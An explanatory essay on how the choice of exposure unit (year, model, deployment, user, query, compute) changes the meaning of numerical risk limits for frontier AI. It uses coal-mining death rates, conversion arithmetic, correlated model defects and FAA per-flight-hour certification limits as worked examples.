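# Choosing the unit of exposure for frontier AI risk limits

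## What a risk limit is and why it needs a unit of exposure

A risk limit is a stated maximum for the probability of a harm of a given severity. Regulators use such limits for aircraft, nuclear plants, ships and rocket launches. Governments and companies now discuss them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, where the harms of concern include cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the creation of biological weapons. A limit also needs a unit of exposure, which is the amount of time or activity the probability applies to, such as a year, a flight hour, or a single request to an AI model. AI policy documents often leave the unit out, even though the same accident record can look better or worse depending on which unit is used to calculate the rate.

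In American coal mining, for example, accidental deaths per ton of coal fell a great deal between 1950 and 1970, while deaths per employee rose slightly. The psychologist Paul Slovic retells this example in *The Psychology of risk*, citing Crouch and Wilson, who published it in 1982. Official figures show the same pattern. The rates below are deaths divided by tons of coal and by number of miners. The counts of deaths and miners come from *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*, published by the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), and the tonnage comes from the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Coal Production, Selected Years, 1949-2011*.

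| US coal mining | 1950 | 1970 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miners | 483,239 | 144,480 | −70% |
| Output, million short tons | 560.4 | 612.7 | +9% |
| Deaths in the year | 643 | 260 | −60% |
| Deaths per million short tons | 1.15 | 0.42 | −63% |
| Deaths per thousand miners | 1.33 | 1.80 | +35% |

The 35% rise overstates the trend because it compares single years, which are noisy. Deaths per thousand miners averaged 1.43 over 1949 to 1951 and 1.53 over 1969 to 1971, a rise of about 7%, which is closer to Slovic's account. The fall in deaths per ton depends less on the choice of years. If 1970 had had 311 deaths, as 1968 did, the rate would still have been only 0.51 per million tons.

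Both trends can hold because output per miner rose from about 1,160 tons a year to about 4,240. A year of work became somewhat more dangerous but yielded more than three and a half times as much coal. Slovic thinks the right rate depends on one's point of view. A country that needs a certain amount of coal will look at deaths per ton, while a labor leader will look at deaths per thousand workers.

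Suppose a regulator in 1950 had set a limit of 1.2 deaths per million tons. The industry would have met it in 1950 and met it easily in 1970. Had the limit instead been 1.5 deaths per thousand miners, the industry would have met it in 1950 and failed it in 1970. The apparent burden is how strict a limit looks, or how safe an industry looks, in a given unit. Here it moved in opposite directions in the two units, although both count the same deaths in the same mines. In *The Risk Game*, Slovic (1997) draws the political conclusion from cases like this one that whoever controls the definition of risk controls which solution will seem rational.

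The limit per ton is also a rate limit, meaning a limit per unit of activity, so the permitted number of deaths grows as the country digs more coal. A total limit, such as a ceiling on deaths in the whole industry per year, would stay the same however much coal the country dug. The two limits have much the same effect when an activity hardly grows, but they diverge for AI because its use grows quickly.

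### The parts of a risk limit

A complete limit has four parts: a harm, a severity, a probability and a unit of exposure. It is easy to write one that lacks the last. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, offer a template in which an AI system may add at most Y percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals, with its help, do economic damage worth X. The harm is there, X is the severity and Y is the probability. But Y points over what? A year, the working life of the system and a single criminal's attempt would give three very different rules. (The paper comes to the question of time later on.)

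Defining the harm in a risk limit also requires deciding which causes of it count. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American rocket launches, which once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The industry later moved to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The overall level of risk allowed hardly changed, even though the new number is more than three times each of the old ones. For AI, they suggest that a limit might cover harm to users and harm by malicious actors but leave out indirect effects such as job losses from automation.

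Severity may be measured in deaths or money, or it may be defined by an event that could lead to harm, such as a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon. Many regulators set one limit for the death of an individual and another for an accident that kills many people at once. They agree fairly well on the first, often using one in a million per year, but differ widely on the second. In one survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable probability of an event with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in a hundred billion per year. Naming the unit therefore makes limits comparable but does not determine the level at which to set them.

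The probability in a risk limit can be the total probability of the harm or only the amount that AI adds to it. For dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues prefer the added amount. They want it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### What there is to count in AI

A flight hour is a fairly natural thing to count. AI offers several candidates, and none of them is obviously the right one.

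A model is a trained AI system, identified by its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Developers keep releasing new versions, and outsiders fine-tune copies (train them further for a special purpose), so it is often unclear whether a changed version counts as a new model. A deployment is one way of using a model, with its own users, tools and safeguards. A public chat service is a deployment, and so is the use of the same model by the developer's own researchers.

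A query is one request to a model and its response, and a user is a person or organisation that sends queries. In an agent run, a model carries out one task over many steps, such as searching a company's files, writing a program and testing it. A run can last from minutes to days. The software usually sends the model a new query at each step, so one run may contain hundreds of queries.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training compute goes into making a model, mostly before anyone uses the model. Running compute goes into answering queries, so it increases with each query.

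An invented example shows how much the choice of unit matters. Each year, a developer releases 2 models and opens 20 deployments. Its 100 million users send 100 billion queries a year, some of them as part of 1 billion agent runs. A regulator limits the risk of a certain catastrophic harm to "one in a million", and the developer's risk is exactly at that limit.

| "One in a million" per … | Exposures in a year (illustrative) | Average number of harms from a year's activity |
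|---|---|---|
| calendar year | 1 | 0.000001 |
| model | 2 | 0.000002 |
| deployment | 20 | 0.00002 |
| user per year | 100 million | 100 |
| agent run | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| query | 100 billion | 100,000 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 100 billion, even though the number in the limit is the same. One failure in a million queries might be an acceptable rate for rude answers, but it is absurdly high for catastrophes. To match the top row, the limit per query would have to be one in a hundred quadrillion. If use doubles and the developer releases no more models than before, the figures for queries and agent runs double, while those for models and calendar years stay the same. The table has no row for compute because a single FLOP is too small a unit for a useful limit, and one would first have to choose a larger quantity.

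### Capability and compute thresholds

Most AI developers do not yet use risk limits. Developers' safety frameworks set out how they will handle severe risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from an industry body, says that capability thresholds are the most common kind of threshold in these frameworks. Governments have used compute thresholds. Neither kind is a limit on risk, though people sometimes call both risk thresholds.

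A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which extra duties apply. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate it and report serious incidents. Training compute is easy to measure and forecast, but it is only loosely related to harm. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a small model may have dangerous capabilities and a large one may have none. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

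A capability threshold is an ability that a model can't have unless the developer adds safeguards, such as the ability to give clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. Capabilities are closer to the harm, and developers can test for them before release. But a capability threshold still leaves out much that affects risk, including how many people would want to misuse the model and how well society could defend itself.

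Koessler and colleagues regard a risk limit as the best of the three in principle, because only it concerns the harm itself. But they argue that nobody should rely on it alone yet, because the risk estimates that would be compared with the limit are unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, so estimates rest on modelling and expert judgment. The worst outcomes are rare events of a kind that is hard to estimate in any field, and some may be dangers that nobody has thought of. Researchers also have a poor understanding of how AI systems work and why they fail. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence on who might attack and where society is vulnerable, so neither has all the relevant knowledge.

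Experts outside that paper mostly share the worry. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, on a scale from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement. The statement that reliable methods of risk estimation are lacking averaged 1.23, and the concern that companies may play down risks to stay within a limit averaged 1.44. Respondents favoured letting risk limits inform deployment decisions (1.22), but the average was 0.00 on whether a breach should automatically block deployment. Schuett is an author of both papers, and the answers are now two years old, but the concern about companies' incentives has probably not faded.

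Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk limits indirectly, to set capability thresholds. The steps are to set the risk limit, map the paths by which a model could contribute to the harm, and look for the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit unless the developer added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, which developers test against day to day. Koessler and colleagues would also let a risk limit inform release decisions directly, as one consideration among several.

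A capability threshold derived from a risk limit still depends on the unit of exposure. A model's test score is the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion do, so anyone who derives a threshold from a yearly risk limit must assume some amount of use. If use later exceeds that amount, the threshold is too lenient even though the model has not changed. A well-chosen unit also does not correct a bad risk estimate. If an estimate per query is ten times too low, converting it to a yearly figure keeps that error and adds any error in the forecast of use.

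Still, limits are worth writing down before the estimates are good. A company that releases a model accepts some risk whether or not it names a figure, and Koessler and colleagues fear that a company left to judge afterwards will find whatever risk it has run acceptable. The unit should be fixed in advance too, because a developer that chooses it after seeing the results can report whichever one makes its risk look lowest, as a mine owner in 1970 could have done by reporting deaths per ton.

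### The units in current AI documents

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) refers to "severe risks posed by a model or system", which identifies the source of the risk but gives no unit of exposure. One could read this as a limit per model, which would give a company with ten models ten allowances, but the clause gives no period over which to count. A company can keep the promise without stating any probability, since the commitments also allow thresholds based on capabilities, safeguards or the setting of use.

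The Frontier Model Forum's brief describes a risk limit as a likelihood together with a magnitude of harm. It cites aviation's limits on the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour as an example that has worked, but it doesn't propose an equivalent of the flight hour for AI. It attributes aviation's success to empirical data and well-understood ways of failing, both of which AI lacks.

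Proposals that do name a unit have mostly chosen time. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI prefer to express a developer's risk tolerance as a product of "quantitative probability and severity per unit of time". Where severity is hard to quantify, they would attach a probability to a described scenario, such as a chance of at most 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That is a total limit, since the 10% stays the same however many queries people send. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the aggregate risk that society will accept from AI systems, which suggests that all developers share one allowance. But they also want each developer to set its own tolerance for now, and if five developers each took 10%, the total risk to society would be well above 10%.

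Koessler and colleagues also lean towards a unit of time, and suggest that 12 months may suit AI because it matches the business year. But they note that building a biological weapon may take several years, so the harm would fall outside the period. A yearly limit therefore has to define both the year in which people use the model and how long afterwards a harm still counts. An answer that a model gives in 2026 may contribute to an attack in 2029, and the limit is incomplete until its drafters decide which year that attack belongs to.

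The evidence on whether anyone has adopted a numerical limit with a stated unit is thin and somewhat old. Campos and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that no AI developer explicitly set its risk tolerance in the way they describe. This is good evidence about early 2025 but weaker evidence about the end of 2026, because developers revise their frameworks often. The EU's figure of 10^25 FLOP is numerical and has legal force, but it measures the size of a training run and does not limit the probability of any harm.

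## How to convert a limit from one unit to another

Converting a limit requires the number of exposures and a formula that links the risk of one exposure to the risk of many. The usual formula assumes that failures are independent. This assumption makes the arithmetic easy but fits AI badly, because millions of people use copies of the same model, and every copy has the same flaws.

### From one exposure to many

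Let p be the probability that a single exposure, say one query, causes the harm that the limit covers. The chance that it causes no harm is 1 − p. If the exposures are independent, so that the outcome of one does not change the odds for the next, the chance of getting through N of them without harm is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one harm is what remains:

chance of at least one harm = 1 − (1 − p)^N

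When Np is small, the chance of at least one harm is very close to Np. Expanding the formula gives Np minus about (Np)²/2, so using Np as a shortcut overstates the chance by a fraction of roughly Np/2. At Np = 0.01 the exact chance is 0.00995 and the error is half a percent. At Np = 0.1 the error is about 5%. At Np = 1 the shortcut gives 100%, but the exact chance is 63%. At Np = 2 the shortcut gives 200%, which cannot be a probability, although Np is still the average number of harms.

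The shortcut can easily fail when the number of exposures is very large. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that once more than a billion users run AI agents, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure can still produce many failures. If a billion users start one run each, Np is 1 and the chance of at least one failure is 63%. If they start ten runs each, that chance is above 99.99%.

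A regulator usually has the opposite problem. It has an annual total, B, and wants the limit for each exposure that would add up to it. Turning the shortcut around gives

p = B / N

If failures are independent, the exact limit per exposure is 1 − (1 − B)^(1/N), but for a B of one in ten thousand this differs from B/N by only 0.005%. Dividing B by N is safe even if failures are related, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can never exceed the sum of their separate chances (Boole's inequality). So if each of N exposures stays within B/N, the total stays within B.

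### Six limits from one annual total

This example uses an invented developer larger than the one in the earlier example. A regulator allows it a total probability of 10^-4 (one in ten thousand) per year of causing a particular catastrophic harm. In year one, the developer has 4 models in 20 deployments. Its 500 million users send a trillion queries, and answering them takes 10^27 FLOP of running compute.

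These figures are all illustrative, but their scale is realistic. By mid-2025, ChatGPT's users were sending over 2.5 billion messages a day (United Nations University, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*), or about 0.9 trillion a year. A year later, OpenAI reported twice as many users as the invented developer has (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026).

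Dividing 10^-4 by 4 gives a limit of 2.5 × 10^-5 per model, and dividing it by 20 gives 5 × 10^-6 per deployment. With 5 × 10^8 users, the limit is 2 × 10^-13 per user per year, and with 10^12 queries, it is 10^-16 per query. The limit per FLOP is 10^-31, which is easier to handle as 10^-7 per 10^24 FLOP, roughly the compute for a billion of this developer's queries. The sixth limit is the annual total, where N is 1.

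In year one, these six limits all allow the same total risk. One can also convert a limit directly from one unit to another, without calculating the annual total. The average user sends 2,000 queries in that year, so dividing the limit per user by 2,000 gives the limit per query. If the average user sent 10,000 queries in another year, the same limit per user would correspond to a limit per query five times lower.

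### Matching the probability to the count

The formula treats every query as equally risky, but most real queries are requests for things like recipes or spreadsheet help, and a few are attempts to obtain something dangerous. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) allows for this by giving each query its own probability of producing a harmful output, p₁, p₂ and so on. The chance of at least one harmful output in N queries is then 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N). When the sum of the probabilities is small, the chance is close to that sum, which is N times their average.

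A limit per query therefore limits the average risk over the queries people actually send. Suppose one query in a billion carries a risk of 10^-7 and the rest carry none. The average is 10^-16, exactly at the limit, although each risky query is a billion times over it. A trillion queries include a thousand risky ones, so the total risk is again 10^-4.

This makes the average hard to estimate from a small test, because a few unusual queries can account for nearly all of it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that rewording a harmful request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. To forecast the tail, Jones and colleagues measured how likely each of 900 test queries was to produce dangerous information and extrapolated to 90,000 queries. Of their misuse forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true risk.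 That was a hundredfold extrapolation, whereas going from 900 queries to a trillion would be about a billionfold.

The limit of 10^-16 is also far below anything that researchers can check directly. Yang and colleagues tested their method of estimating rare failures on small models, for events with probabilities down to 10^-9, which is ten million times higher than this limit. Converting a limit by division can therefore produce one that nobody can show a model meets.

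A cruder mistake is to multiply a failure rate by the wrong count. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives a conversion for copyright, which it labels a rough illustration. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, failed 0.6% of the copyright items in a benchmark of hostile requests, but the paper estimates that only about 1% of real queries are of this kind. A platform with 3.6 million queries a year would therefore have about 216 failures, whereas applying the 0.6% rate to all queries would give 21,600.

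The figure of 216 is still a count of bad answers rather than harms. The paper then multiplies it by the chance that a failure leads to legal action (about 0.2%) and by the average damages (about $31,600), which gives an expected loss of around $10,000 a year. A limit on catastrophic harm needs a similar conversion from dangerous answers to actual attacks, but there is much less evidence for that than for copyright suits.

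### How unchanged limits behave when use grows

In year two, the illustrative developer has 1.5 times as many models, 3 times as many deployments and twice as many users as in year one. Queries rise tenfold and running compute fivefold, so the average query takes half as much compute as before. The regulator leaves every limit unchanged.

| Unit of exposure (all figures illustrative) | Year one | Limit per unit | Year two | Annual risk the limit allows in year two |
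|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 4 | 2.5 × 10^-5 | 6 | 1.5 × 10^-4 |
| Deployment | 20 | 5 × 10^-6 | 60 | 3 × 10^-4 |
| User per year | 5 × 10^8 | 2 × 10^-13 | 10^9 | 2 × 10^-4 |
| Query | 10^12 | 10^-16 | 10^13 | 10^-3 |
| FLOP of running compute | 10^27 | 10^-31 | 5 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^-4 |
| Calendar year | 1 | 10^-4 | 1 | 10^-4 |

The total risk a limit allows grows by the same factor as the number of units. If the number of queries grows tenfold, a fixed limit per query allows the total risk to rise from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand. To hold the total at one in ten thousand, the regulator would have to make the limit per query ten times stricter.

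Now suppose the developer does keep its annual risk at exactly 10^-4. Its risk per query falls to 10^-17, a tenth of the per-query limit, and its risk per model is a third below the per-model limit. Its annual risk only just meets the limit and is no lower than before. Neither description is misleading in itself. An annual limit stays the same, but meeting it takes more work as use grows. If failures are independent, the developer had to make the average query ten times safer to stay within the limit, and a slower-growing competitor would have had less to do.

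Real use also grows unevenly. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that monthly users of Google's chatbot app rose by about 54% in the year to October 2026. Over the same year, use by customers who connect directly to Google's models rose from 7 billion to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute (tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write). An unchanged limit per app user would have let the app's total risk grow by about half, while an unchanged limit per token would have let the direct service's total risk more than quadruple. The two figures cover different services, so they do not show how much each user's activity grew.

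Counts can also change too quickly for an annual review to catch. Google (2025) reported that queries to the same app had tripled from one quarter to the next. A regulator that used the latest count to set a per-query limit at the start of that period would have allowed three times the intended risk within months.

### Two developers, two rankings

The choice of unit can also change which of two developers appears riskier. Developer A is the illustrative developer in year one, with an annual risk of 10^-4 over 10^12 queries. Developer B, also invented, has an annual risk of 10^-5 over 10^10 queries.

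| | Annual risk | Queries per year | Risk per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A (illustrative) | 10^-4 | 10^12 | 10^-16 |
| Developer B (illustrative) | 10^-5 | 10^10 | 10^-15 |

B is ten times safer than A per year, but A is ten times safer per query. An annual limit of 5 × 10^-5 would permit B and stop A, while a per-query limit of 5 × 10^-16 would permit A and stop B.

As with coal, where the country and the miners had reason to look at different rates, the useful ranking depends on the decision. Company A is more likely to cause a catastrophe this year because its annual risk is higher. But the choice of who should handle a fixed amount of work depends on the risk per query, which is lower for A. Answering A's trillion queries would take a hundred companies like B, and if their failures were independent, their combined annual risk would be about 10^-3, ten times A's. A rule that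 closed A and let B operate could therefore raise the total risk if A's customers moved to companies like B.

Something close to this reversal appears in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, which also estimates how well chatbots respond to American teenagers in distress. For conversations about suicide attempts, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol has a monthly burden of potential harm about 14 times that of Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5, but it also has about 20 times as many such conversations (an estimated 46,200 against 2,300). Dividing the burden by the number of conversations gives about 0.34 for the OpenAI model and 0.52 for Anthropic's, so the OpenAI model does better per conversation despite its larger total. The estimates rest on rough proxies for each company's share of teenage users, and an AI model graded the answers, so the difference per conversation is less reliable than the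 difference in scale.

### When failures share a cause

The illustrative developer's trillion queries all go to four sets of weights. If one of those models gives dangerous help whenever a request has some rare combination of features, every copy of it does the same. One failure then makes others more likely, so the failures are not independent.

People who scale up failure rates from tests generally know that failures may not be independent. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) gives a model the same prompts many times and uses the share of bad answers to project failures in sustained use. Broadwater assumes independence for modelling convenience, but warns that answers may be correlated, which could make the margins of error too narrow.

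Software engineers dealt with correlated failures long before language models. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe how failures cluster when similar inputs repeatedly hit the same weak spot, or when a first failure corrupts a program's internal state. Agent runs seem vulnerable to both, since each step usually builds on the text of earlier steps. Salako and Zhao find that assuming independence is sometimes still cautious, but not reliably so. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, note that even small departures from independence can greatly change the result.

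*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) gives a simple model of a shared defect in aircraft software. The software is either free of dangerous faults, in which case it survives any number of flights, or it has one, in which case each flight carries some chance of failure. The chance of surviving n flights is therefore the probability that the software is fault-free, plus the probability that it is faulty times the chance that faulty software survives n flights.

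For an AI model, let q be the probability that it has the defect and r the probability that a query causes the harm if the defect is there. Subtracting the chance of survival from 1 gives

annual risk = q(1 − (1 − r)^N)

As N grows, (1 − r)^N shrinks towards zero and the annual risk levels off at q. The chance r comes from variation among queries, while q expresses uncertainty about whether the model has the defect. To give q a practical meaning, Rushby and colleagues suggest asking how many of 100 systems that had passed the same checks would ever fail because of such a fault.

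In an illustrative model, q = 10^-3 and r = 10^-9. The last column shows what the risk would be if each query failed independently with the same overall probability, qr = 10^-12.

| Queries in the year (illustrative) | Annual risk, shared defect | Annual risk divided by queries | Annual risk if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^8 | 9.5 × 10^-5 | 9.5 × 10^-13 | 1.0 × 10^-4 |
| 10^9 | 6.3 × 10^-4 | 6.3 × 10^-13 | 1.0 × 10^-3 |
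| 10^10 | 1.0 × 10^-3 | 1.0 × 10^-13 | 1.0 × 10^-2 |
| 10^12 | 1.0 × 10^-3 | 1.0 × 10^-15 | 0.63 |

When use grows ten-thousandfold, from 10^8 to 10^12 queries, the annual risk grows only about tenfold. The average risk per query therefore falls by a factor of about 950, and a developer could report that fall as progress even though the model is no safer. The chance that any particular query does harm is still 10^-12. The average falls because, if the defect exists, a trillion queries set it off about a thousand times, and those thousand failures count as one bad year in the annual risk.

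Scaling a risk estimate down is more dangerous than scaling it up. Suppose an assessor knows that the annual risk is 10^-3 at a trillion queries and scales it down in proportion for a trial with 100 million. The estimate is 10^-7, but the true figure is about 950 times higher. Restricting use also reduces risk less than one would expect. Cutting the trillion queries by 99% leaves the annual risk almost unchanged, and the developer would have to cut them to about 105 million to bring the risk below 10^-4.

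Boole's inequality still holds, so a model that met the limit of 10^-16 per query would also meet the annual limit. But a shared defect can make the per-query limit much stricter than the annual limit requires. If better testing reduced q to 10^-4, the annual risk would be within the annual limit of 10^-4 at any volume of use, but the chance of harm from a given query would be 10^-13, still a thousand times the per-query limit.

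Whether the stricter limit is excessive depends on whether the harm can repeat. With q at 10^-4, there is a one-in-ten-thousand chance of about 1,000 failures in a year, which averages 0.1 failures a year. The annual probability leaves out most of the expected damage if each failure could be a separate catastrophe, but it is the better measure if the developer would withdraw the model after the first failure.

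Using several models does not guarantee that their failures are independent either. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that dangerous errors concentrated in a small set of medical questions. All 34 models in the study got the worst question wrong, and 33 made a high-risk error on it. If the illustrative developer's four models each had a separate defect with probability 10^-3, the developer's total risk could approach 4 × 10^-3, but it would stay near 10^-3 if the models either all had the same defect or all lacked it.

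A record of safe use is also evidence about q. By Bayes' rule, 10^8 queries without harm would lower q only from 1.0 × 10^-3 to about 0.9 × 10^-3, because even a defective model would probably cause no harm in that many. After 10^10 harmless queries, q would be about 5 × 10^-8. Rushby and colleagues think that aircraft certification works partly in this way. A type of aircraft might make a thousand test flights, but may make 100 million or more flights over its lifetime. The tests can justify confidence in the first six months of a small fleet, though not in the whole lifetime, and those months then supply evidence for the next six with a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar staged release for self-driving vehicles.

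For AI, the argument holds only if later queries resemble earlier ones, and attackers have a strong incentive to try something new. Staging also doesn't change the eventual chance of failure, q, if the developer keeps expanding until something goes wrong. It lowers the risk of catastrophe only if smaller failures expose the defect first and the developer notices them and stops. A new model, or an old one after substantial retraining, needs its own estimate of q.

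## Aviation: limits per flight hour

Aircraft designers have worked with a numerical limit per unit of activity for about half a century. A failure in an airliner's systems that could kill several people should have a probability of no more than about one in a billion (10^-9) per flight hour. The Frontier Model Forum's brief cites this kind of limit as a success. But the figure was never a limit on how often airliners may crash, and aviation regulators do not rely on it alone.

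### Where one in a billion comes from

An appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024) traces the figure to the British rules for Concorde. The document is an advisory circular from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. In the 1960s, the British aviation authority put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours (10^-6). It estimated that roughly a tenth of those accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems. The probability of a severe accident from all system-related causes together should therefore be below 10^-7 per flight hour.

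To check a design against that total, engineers had to find every way in which its systems could cause a catastrophe, estimate the probability of each and add them up. While certifying Concorde, the British authority found this onerous and somewhat impractical. It therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total. (A failure condition is a state, caused by one or more failures, that affects the aircraft or the people in it.) The whole derivation fits on one line:

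10^-6 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

The last step divides a total by a count, just as converting an annual limit into a limit per query does, but the count here is the number of failure conditions. This lets engineers check each condition separately, but it also makes the total risk depend on the number of conditions as well as the hours flown. If a design had 300 catastrophic conditions, each exactly at the limit, every condition would pass, but the total would be 3 × 10^-7 per flight hour, three times what the British authority had in mind.

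Of the three inputs, the accident rate was an order-of-magnitude figure, the tenth was a rough estimate and the 100 was an assumption. The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982, and the numbers have stayed the same since. The FAA applies them loosely because data on how often components fail are rarely exact. For a catastrophic condition, the limit is "on the order of" 10^-9 per flight hour. A calculated value up to three times higher can still pass, and the FAA may accept even higher values in some cases.

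Less severe failures have looser limits, and each limit has a version in words and a version in numbers.

| Severity | Typical effect | Limit in words | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | May happen one or more times in the life of each aircraft | About 10^-3 |
| Major | Distress and possibly injuries among passengers | Unlikely in the life of any one aircraft, but may happen several times across a number of them | About 10^-5 |
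| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | May happen a few times in the life of all aircraft of the type | About 10^-7 |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | No case anticipated in the life of all aircraft of the type | About 10^-9 |

Every row gives its numerical limit per flight hour, but the unit of exposure in the verbal limits widens as the harm gets worse, from the life of one aircraft to the life of every aircraft of the same type.

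### Averaging over a flight

The FAA defines the average probability per flight hour as the number of times a failure condition is likely to occur over the operating life of all aircraft of a type, divided by the total hours they fly. Engineers normally estimate the length of an average flight, calculate the probability of the failure condition on that flight, and divide by the length in hours. If a fault can stay hidden for many flights, they average the probability over all the flights between inspections, because the fault is more likely to be present just before an inspection than just after one.

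A limit per flight hour works well for failures that could happen at any point in a flight, but badly for a failure that is dangerous only at takeoff. Suppose such a failure has a probability of 5 × 10^-9 per flight, and the aircraft's average flight lasts ten hours. Dividing by ten gives 5 × 10^-10 per flight hour, which is within the limit, even though the failure poses no danger for at least nine of those hours. A manufacturer could lower the figure by designing the aircraft for longer routes, without making takeoff any safer.

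The FAA therefore makes an exception for failure conditions that matter only in certain phases of flight. They have to meet the limit in those phases, and their risk can't be averaged over the rest of the flight. The engineer divides the probability per flight by one hour, however long the flight actually is. The takeoff failure then comes to 5 × 10^-9 per flight hour. The design fails because this exceeds both the 10^-9 limit and the 3 × 10^-9 that the FAA might tolerate.

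Dividing by one hour changes the units but not the number, so for these hazards the limit is effectively a limit per flight. The exception is more lenient for flights shorter than an hour. If the same failure had the same probability on an aircraft making half-hour flights, dividing by the real duration would give 10^-8, twice the figure under the exception. Both aircraft take off once per flight, and the exception gives them the same figure.

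Some risks increase with flight length in a way that an average flight does not capture. For example, a slow hydraulic leak might be harmless on a flight of average length but critical on a longer one. In such cases, the FAA tells engineers to replace the average flight with a model that better represents the average risk.

An average over the fleet can also conceal a few aircraft in serious danger. One example in the circular involves two failures that are catastrophic only in combination. The first is a hidden fault that arises at a rate of 4 × 10^-6 per hour. Mechanics check for it every 1,000 hours, so its probability reaches about 4 in 1,000 by the time of the inspection. The second failure has a probability of 2.5 × 10^-7 on a 2.5-hour flight. The product of these two probabilities is 10^-9, which satisfies the average limit. But shortly before inspection, about four in every thousand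 aircraft would be flying with the hidden fault, and on those aircraft the second failure alone would cause a catastrophe.

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which revised the certification rules, added limits for this situation. Manufacturers must first remove such pairs of failures where practical. The FAA's example is Lauda Air Flight 004, which crashed after two failures in a thrust reverser, the device that redirects an engine's thrust to slow the aircraft on landing. The remedy was a third lock, so that a catastrophe would take three failures instead of two. Where a pair has to remain, the probability of the hidden fault must not exceed 1 in 1,000. Once that fault is present, the probability of the failures that would complete the catastrophe must not exceed about 10^-5 per flight hour. The design in the circular's example breaks the 1-in-1,000 limit, although its average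 is acceptable.

### The life of a fleet

The regulation requires each catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", which it has defined since 2024 as a condition that nobody expects to occur even once in the combined working lives of all aircraft of the same type. The 10^-9 figure is in the circular rather than the regulation. The circular does not have the force of law and offers the figure as an aid to engineering judgment.

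The definition in words is a total limit because it covers the fleet's whole life, while the number is a rate limit. How well they agree depends on the size of the fleet. For example, if a hypothetical type of aircraft has 5,000 built and each flies 60,000 hours before it retires, the fleet flies 3 × 10^8 hours in all. The table shows the average number of catastrophic events over that fleet's life if each failure condition is exactly at 10^-9.

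| Hours flown by the whole fleet (illustrative) | Events from one failure condition | Events from 100 failure conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 10^7 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 10^8 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 3 × 10^8 | 0.3 | 30 |
| 10^9 | 1 | 100 |

For a single condition, the number and the words agree fairly well. With an average of 0.3 events, the chance of the condition ever occurring is about 26%, so one could reasonably say that nobody anticipates it. Over 100 conditions the average is 30 events, and it would be very odd to say that nobody anticipates those. The design would still comply, because the regulation applies the test to each condition separately. Each condition would need a limit of about 2 × 10^-11, more than 40 times stricter, to give the fleet an even chance of completing its life without any such event.

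The test also applies to each type separately. The FAA says its aim has been for such a condition never to occur on any airliner under the rule. But it issues a type certificate for one design at a time, much as a regulator might approve AI models one by one, so each manufacturer answers only for its own fleet. If ten types each have a 26% chance of some catastrophic event, the chance of an event in at least one type is about 95%.

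The FAA responds to this arithmetic by saying that the numbers do not represent its goals or expectations for accident rates. It has kept them because aircraft certified this way have proved acceptably safe in service. The figure of 30 is also an upper bound, which a fleet would reach only if all 100 conditions were exactly at the limit.

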